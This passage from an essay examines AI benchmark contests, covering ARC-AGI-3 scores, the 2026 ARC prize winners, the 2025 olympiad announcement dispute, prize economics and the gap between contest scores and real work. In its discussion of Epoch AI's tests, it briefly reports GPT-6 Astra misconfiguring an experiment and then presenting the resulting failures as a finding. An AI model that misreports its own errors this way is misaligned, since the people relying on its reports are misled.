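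The organisers now report two kinds of score. In their Standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Their Provider Adapter set-up uses the developer's own way of preserving reasoning, along with compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the first pair of results in September, and Faisal reports those from later in the year:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
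|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In November, Mowshowitz put Fable 5.2's score at 79%, slightly below the figure in the table. Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard set-up on either figure.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It condensed what it learned into logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the game. Its best Standard result cost about $26,000, and its 99.9% score cost about $19,000. In the Standard set-up, more reasoning also made the test cheaper. At medium effort, the model scored 38.6%, and the test cost $48,000 because the model needed many more moves to get through the games.

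### Whether the adapted set-up counts as preparation

The Provider Adapter mostly does not count as contest-specific preparation. Its two features contain nothing about games, and OpenAI offers them as ordinary settings to developers who build on its models. People playing the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Taking that memory away from a model probably tests something other than what most people mean by learning a new game.

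There is still a good case for the Standard set-up, because each developer preserves reasoning in its own way and adapted scores therefore compare combinations of model and software. The Standard scores compare models under the same conditions, although they partly measure how well a model writes notes to itself. Gemini 4 Argon's score almost doubles with an adapter, which suggests that the Standard set-up holds back more than OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is good evidence of what it can do in these games with suitable software, but it does not show that Astra is better than Fable 5.2, for which Faisal gives no adapted score.

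*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold called Schema, which comes closer to contest preparation. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. In July it reached 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13% on the same games without it. The models' internal settings did not change, so they already had the necessary abilities but needed a procedure that suited the task.

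That procedure is a sensible way to investigate any unfamiliar system with fixed rules, so part of it might transfer. But Zeng and colleagues tested it on the public games, which anyone can play while designing a scaffold. They also reran games that had scored below 80, using a different model or more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The organisers had not verified the scores. The 99% on the public games is therefore weaker evidence than a similar score on the semi-private ones would be.

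Software cannot explain the whole rise. The best Standard score went from below 1% in March to 62.7% in September, and the models also changed over those months. Developers may have trained the newer models on many invented games, much as they could generate grid puzzles. Neither set-up measures how much such practice a model has had. A test on games of a clearly different design would be more informative than another perfect score on the current ones.

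### The 2026 winners

The organisers announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls this the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Three other teams passed 85%, and the four shared a $150,000 bonus. ARC Prize had guaranteed the grand prize to the top scorer, whatever the score, because this was the benchmark's last year in the contest (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). Chen's score would also have met the old 85% requirement.

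Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed because it requires 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% but was ineligible, since entries must run offline and contestants must publish their work.

The best ARC-AGI-2 contest score rose from 24% to 91% in a year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. It ran on four L4 GPUs, the same type and number of chips that contestants had in 2025, so faster hardware does not explain the rise. But it used a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which anyone can download. To fit the model's 176 billion parameters onto these chips, Frieder removed some parts of the network, stored most of the rest at very low precision, and trained the compressed version to imitate the original.

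For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model wrote and tested programs independently, and another step inspected their solutions and revised the answers. For the games, the model tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. The system scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3. These are public leaderboard scores, so they are not directly comparable with the winners' private scores. Frieder also used reinforcement learning to improve the model, and concludes that the result came from a combination of many choices.

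Tufa Labs put more emphasis on the underlying model. ARC Prize (2026) gave the team a prize for the best ARC-AGI-3 entry in June. At the time, its system had a small Qwen model write and run Python as it played. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the system worse, and credited its gains to better models and to letting the model see the board as an image. The third-placed entrant had built a more elaborate system, in which one step proposed several actions and another chose among them, but its best run had all of that switched off.

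These accounts are compatible. Contestants in both 2026 tracks could start from far better open models than NVIDIA's winners had in 2025. Making those models run on small machines then took a good deal of engineering. Running the 2025 winner's method on a 2026 model would help separate the contribution of the better models from that of the engineering. Without that comparison, the rise from 24% to 91% measures progress in the whole open field, including the companies that trained the models, more than it measures the contestants' own ideas.

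The organisers plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether a system can come up with new ideas, which the organisers call the "invention gap". This may depart from the earlier benchmarks. Writing about o3 in 2024, Chollet said that AGI would have arrived once nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Ordinary people rarely find it easy to invent something new, so a model could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still match most people.

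## Why developers pursue these targets, and what the pursuit costs

OpenAI's most expensive run on the ARC puzzles in 2024 cost an estimated $456,000 and could not win any of the prize money, so the company must have expected some other benefit. The obvious one is publicity, but a public target can also attract staff and investors, raise morale, set a deadline and provide an outside check on research. Developers mention most of these benefits, usually just after a win, when they have a strong reason to call the effort worthwhile. A company's private messages, and choices that required it to give something up, are better evidence of what it wanted.

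### What IBM gained from chess and a quiz show

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which used 480 chips designed only for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Kasparov wanted a rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine. Another match would have shown whether Kasparov could find a weakness, but it could only have hurt the publicity IBM had already gained from winning. Deep Blue's designers also received the $100,000 Fredkin Prize, which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had offered in 1980. IBM had employed members of the team since 1989, so the prize can have covered only a small part of the project's cost.

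IBM's next public challenge was the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. By 2010 a core team of about 20 researchers had spent three years on a question-answering system called Watson. In February 2011 Watson beat two of the show's most successful champions. IBM then used the Watson name for a range of commercial products, including some for cancer doctors.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on one of these in 2012. University of Texas auditors later put the centre's spending at about $62 million, and the centre never used the system to treat patients. The auditors examined purchasing and expressly gave no opinion on the technology. More direct evidence came in 2018, when the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about a different product, Watson for Oncology. The documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations, and training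 on invented patients instead of real ones. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

IBM could test Watson on thousands of old *Jeopardy!* clues, each with a short, agreed answer, whereas a cancer doctor works from incomplete records and specialists may disagree about the best treatment. The medical products differed from the quiz system, so their failure is not a clean test of whether success at the quiz carries over to medicine. But the quiz had given IBM a famous name to sell in medicine before it had a medical product that worked.

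### Investors and recruits

The best evidence that a contest win can affect a company's finances is an email from August 2017. An early OpenAI bot had just beaten a leading professional at one-on-one Dota 2. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair and main donor, wrote to colleagues: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The next step was a for-profit company, which could raise far more money than a charity.

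OpenAI published the email in December 2024, while Musk was suing it, and chose messages that helped its case. But Musk had written it privately, not to impress the public. He and OpenAI's other leaders had already been discussing a for-profit company that summer, so the win affected the timing more than the idea. The talks broke down over who would control the company, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until 2019.

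Olympiad gold served as a selling point years before an AI system won it. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the OpenAI team, the investor Sonya Huang recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had included it in his slides when he pitched to the firm in 2021. She remembered thinking that it seemed "really far away". Altman wrote after the 2025 result that gold had been a dream that felt unrealistic when OpenAI began, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Huang's recollection shows that OpenAI thought investors would understand the goal, which is harder to say of most technical measures of a language model. But her memory of a four-year-old slide doesn't show that it influenced the investment.

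Recruitment is a plausible motive because many AI researchers used to enter these contests. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* (2025) argues that the public impression of being ahead can matter a great deal for hiring them. But OpenAI was already among the top four employers of former olympiad gold medallists before it had a medal itself, according to data collected by xquant in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*. Companies that employ many former contestants may therefore choose these contests partly because their staff care about them.

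Sheryl Hsu's account supports this. She told Scientific American that she and Alexander Wei had both done mathematics competitions, that the olympiad was well known among OpenAI's researchers, and that it was "really inspiring to push specifically for that". Her account is also the clearest evidence that morale is a motive, though she was speaking after her project had succeeded.

### A deadline and an outside check

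The olympiad is held in July, and a team whose model isn't ready has to wait a year. Wei said his group had seen its results improve and "wanted to make a mad dash". He had been thinking about mathematical proofs for much longer. In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Brown asked him when a model would win gold, and Wei thought 2025 very unlikely. The deadline seems to have turned a long-standing interest into a two-month project. The contest also gave the team a way to settle an internal argument about Wei's technique, which Brown recalls met a good deal of scepticism.

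OpenAI learned less from the 2025 olympiad, as an outside check on its model, than one might expect. It decided to try the problems after seeing how the model did on related tasks, and had found in its own tests that the model was even better at problems from the Putnam, the undergraduate contest. Epoch AI makes a similar point about outsiders who had followed the field, but says the medal should change the minds of people who didn't know AI could solve such problems. The check was therefore most useful to people who knew least about AI, which makes it hard to separate from publicity. It would have been stronger if OpenAI had entered officially, because the organisers could then have reported a failure too.

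### The July 2025 argument over who announced first

OpenAI announced its gold-medal score on Saturday 19 July 2025, at about 6 pm in eastern Australia, just after the olympiad's closing ceremony there. Google DeepMind announced the same score the following Monday. Of the two, only Google DeepMind had officially entered, and Euronews (2025) notes that OpenAI published its result before any official verification.

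Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI safety, accused OpenAI of putting publicity ahead of the students, in an exchange collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Samin said the companies cooperating with the olympiad met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing until 28 July or later. Someone involved told him that OpenAI could probably have joined the meeting if it had asked to cooperate. On this view, OpenAI chose, "by default or otherwise", not to learn what the others had agreed.

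Brown replied that before posting he had spoken to an organiser, who asked him to wait until the ceremony was over, and that OpenAI had waited. Willison quotes him as adding that nobody had asked for a longer delay. About two months earlier, the olympiad had invited OpenAI to take part in a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language version. He also wrote that OpenAI wasn't in touch with the olympiad, which is imprecise given the invitation.

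Hassabis said Google had held back because the olympiad's board wanted AI developers to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Google had since received permission to publish. Thang Luong also told Axios that Google had waited out of respect for the students. Willison had repeated a rumour that Google was only waiting for its publicity department, but later corrected it.

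Accounts differ on how long the delay was. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that some people said a week and others ten days. Samin's date of 28 July is nine days after the ceremony. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) reports that OpenAI's post prompted Google to bring its announcement forward, while the start-up Harmonic kept to 28 July. The cooperating companies had therefore probably agreed on that date, though Hassabis did not mention one.

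Nothing suggests that OpenAI had accepted it. Samin also passed on a coordinator's claim that OpenAI had posted too early even by Brown's account, but Mowshowitz places the post after the ceremony and before the closing party. An article reposted by techandroidgu (2025) points out that Samin's complaint rested on hearsay and a screenshot of a comment by someone named Joseph Myers, who had not confirmed that it was genuine. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had broken no agreement but had failed to honour the competition or allow verification properly. He was more forgiving because a small team had done the work at the last minute.

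Both companies behaved as if a few days mattered. OpenAI published within hours of the ceremony, without official marks, and Google announced before the date it had apparently agreed to. Google may instead have seen no point in protecting the students' publicity once OpenAI had taken some of it. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had taken most of the attention, and one commentator he quotes wrote, "Miss the moment, lose the narrative." Another replied that a better result from Google would have changed the story whenever it came. The two scores were identical, so the order of announcement was one of the few differences between the results. Nobody has measured what the two-day lead brought OpenAI in users, staff or investment.

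Google could still call its result the first gold-level performance to be officially graded. In 2026 the Chinese companies Xiaohongshu and Huawei could claim another first, a perfect score. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* quotes one company as saying that no language model had achieved this "under the IMO's official judging process". That qualification matters because several released models also scored full marks on the 2026 paper in unofficial tests.

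Neither company has set out its motives in detail. For Xiaohongshu, which is known for its social media app, an official mark offered recognition that its own test results could not. It released a related model the following month, and the timing suggests that the medal also served as advance publicity. That explanation fits a newcomer better than it fits Google, whose models already had hundreds of millions of users.

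### Prize money and what entrants spend

Entrants often spend far more than a prize is worth. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne won it in October 2004. According to the prize's organisers, the 26 teams together spent more than $100 million, an average of nearly $4 million each. With equal chances of winning, each team could have expected about $385,000 in prize money. The teams must have hoped for other returns or overestimated their chances. The winning team's backer, Paul Allen, spent more than $20 million, though he could also license the technology to Richard Branson's Virgin Galactic.

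*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, tested the effect of prizes on a much larger sample, the awards for farm machinery that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered between 1839 and 1939. The prizes attracted many more entrants and appeared to improve the quality of patents in the chosen fields. The effect was especially clear when the society chose categories by strict rotation, which makes it less likely that the prizes only seemed to work because the organisers had picked fields that were already advancing. Medals had more effect than money, presumably because a medal helped a manufacturer sell machines to farmers, much as an olympiad score may help a company sell access to a model.

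In *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Fiona Murray and three co-authors studied a later X Prize, which offered $10 million for highly fuel-efficient cars. They found that the incentives were more varied than economic theory assumes and included publicity, and that defining the target and running the contest were harder than theorists had allowed for. Neither study included AI companies, and a modern laboratory can buy publicity in ways that a Victorian plough-maker could not. But both studies make it less surprising that developers pursue medals with no prize money.

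Prize money in AI is small for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research in 2024, a thousand times the AI Mathematical Olympiad's $5 million grand prize. The prize would matter much more to a university group or a start-up, which would also lose least by having to publish its models.

### Staff, computation and work not done

A contest can take little extra effort if developers would have done most of the work anyway. The two-month final push by OpenAI's three-person olympiad team adds up to six months of one person's time. That excludes the earlier research and the shared systems, but counting all of those as olympiad work would be misleading because OpenAI needed them for its products.

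Brown and Hsu both defended the project on these grounds. After years of working on poker and Diplomacy, Brown no longer thought building single-task systems was the best use of time. Hsu told Scientific American that OpenAI's goal was "not necessarily to write papers or win competitions", and that everything the team did also had to help build general models.

Their remarks explain why the later mathematical milestones needed less special work than the game systems had. But the remarks also help OpenAI present its medal as a sign of general ability, so its actions are a better test. OpenAI seems to have done little that served only the contest. It avoided Lean and did not even tidy up its proofs.

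Brown had made the same choice earlier, when no medal was at stake. About a year before the olympiad, the Stanford professor whose problem he kept trying on new models proposed that they work together on hard mathematics. Brown answered that OpenAI should improve general reasoning first, and that the models would eventually be able to help. In July 2025 his answer still looked doubtful because the professor's problem remained unsolved. General models solved many open problems in 2026, which supports his judgement, although a specialised project might have solved the professor's problem sooner.

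A contest attempt also uses chips that could be running another experiment, and longer tasks occupy them for longer. A team can rehearse a nine-hour olympiad attempt many times, but Brown pointed out that if a model thinks for 1,500 hours, each test of it also takes 1,500 hours, or about two months.

Of everything a company gives up to pursue these targets, the work it never began is the hardest to see. Ashvin Nair worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and now leads model development at the coding company Cursor. Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) summarises his view that gold at the informatics olympiad had felt reachable in 2022, but "somehow didn't change the world" when OpenAI achieved it. He also argues that reinforcement learning does not generalise beyond the kinds of task a model was trained on. If he is right, effort spent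 on contest problems takes more away from other work than Brown and Hsu suggest.

### Whether contests explain the weakness in ordinary work

Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In the October 2026 round, the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a failing score because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work from an employee.

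The mistakes were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered graphic. Both did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

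In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that newer models still fell short of the employee standard in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude's score rose by 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's did not rise. The tasks and the standard both come from one organisation, but its staff could see a difference that the index did not show.

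Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The three researchers have a stake in this view because they were launching a research organisation whose programme depends partly on it. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found something similar. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

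Tests by Hong and colleagues, METR, and Kapoor and colleagues measure the gap between scores and usefulness but do not trace its cause, so they do not establish that companies have neglected open-ended work because they were chasing medals. Hong and colleagues give the idea some support when they list training aimed at benchmarks among the reasons why scores exaggerate usefulness.

A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Mathematics and programming would therefore have improved faster even without olympiads. Contests favour the same subjects because organisers also need answers they can mark, so contests and AI progress would go together without either causing the other. AI that can program is also easy to sell, which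 gives developers another reason to concentrate on programming.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't settle whether contests divert effort either, because the companies also differ in their data, training and customers. OpenAI has announced more contest wins than Anthropic and its model did worse on Epoch AI's tasks, as the diversion theory would predict, but Anthropic's model also failed to reach the standard. The 2025 olympiad project was partly an attempt to improve models at work that is hard to verify, so in that respect it worked against the supposed diversion.

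A developer could test the theory by training two versions of a model with the same budget, one with a large share of contest problems and the other with more open-ended work, and having judges compare them blind. If the version with fewer contest problems did better on tasks like Epoch AI's, the difference would be a direct estimate of how much the contest work had reduced performance on those tasks.
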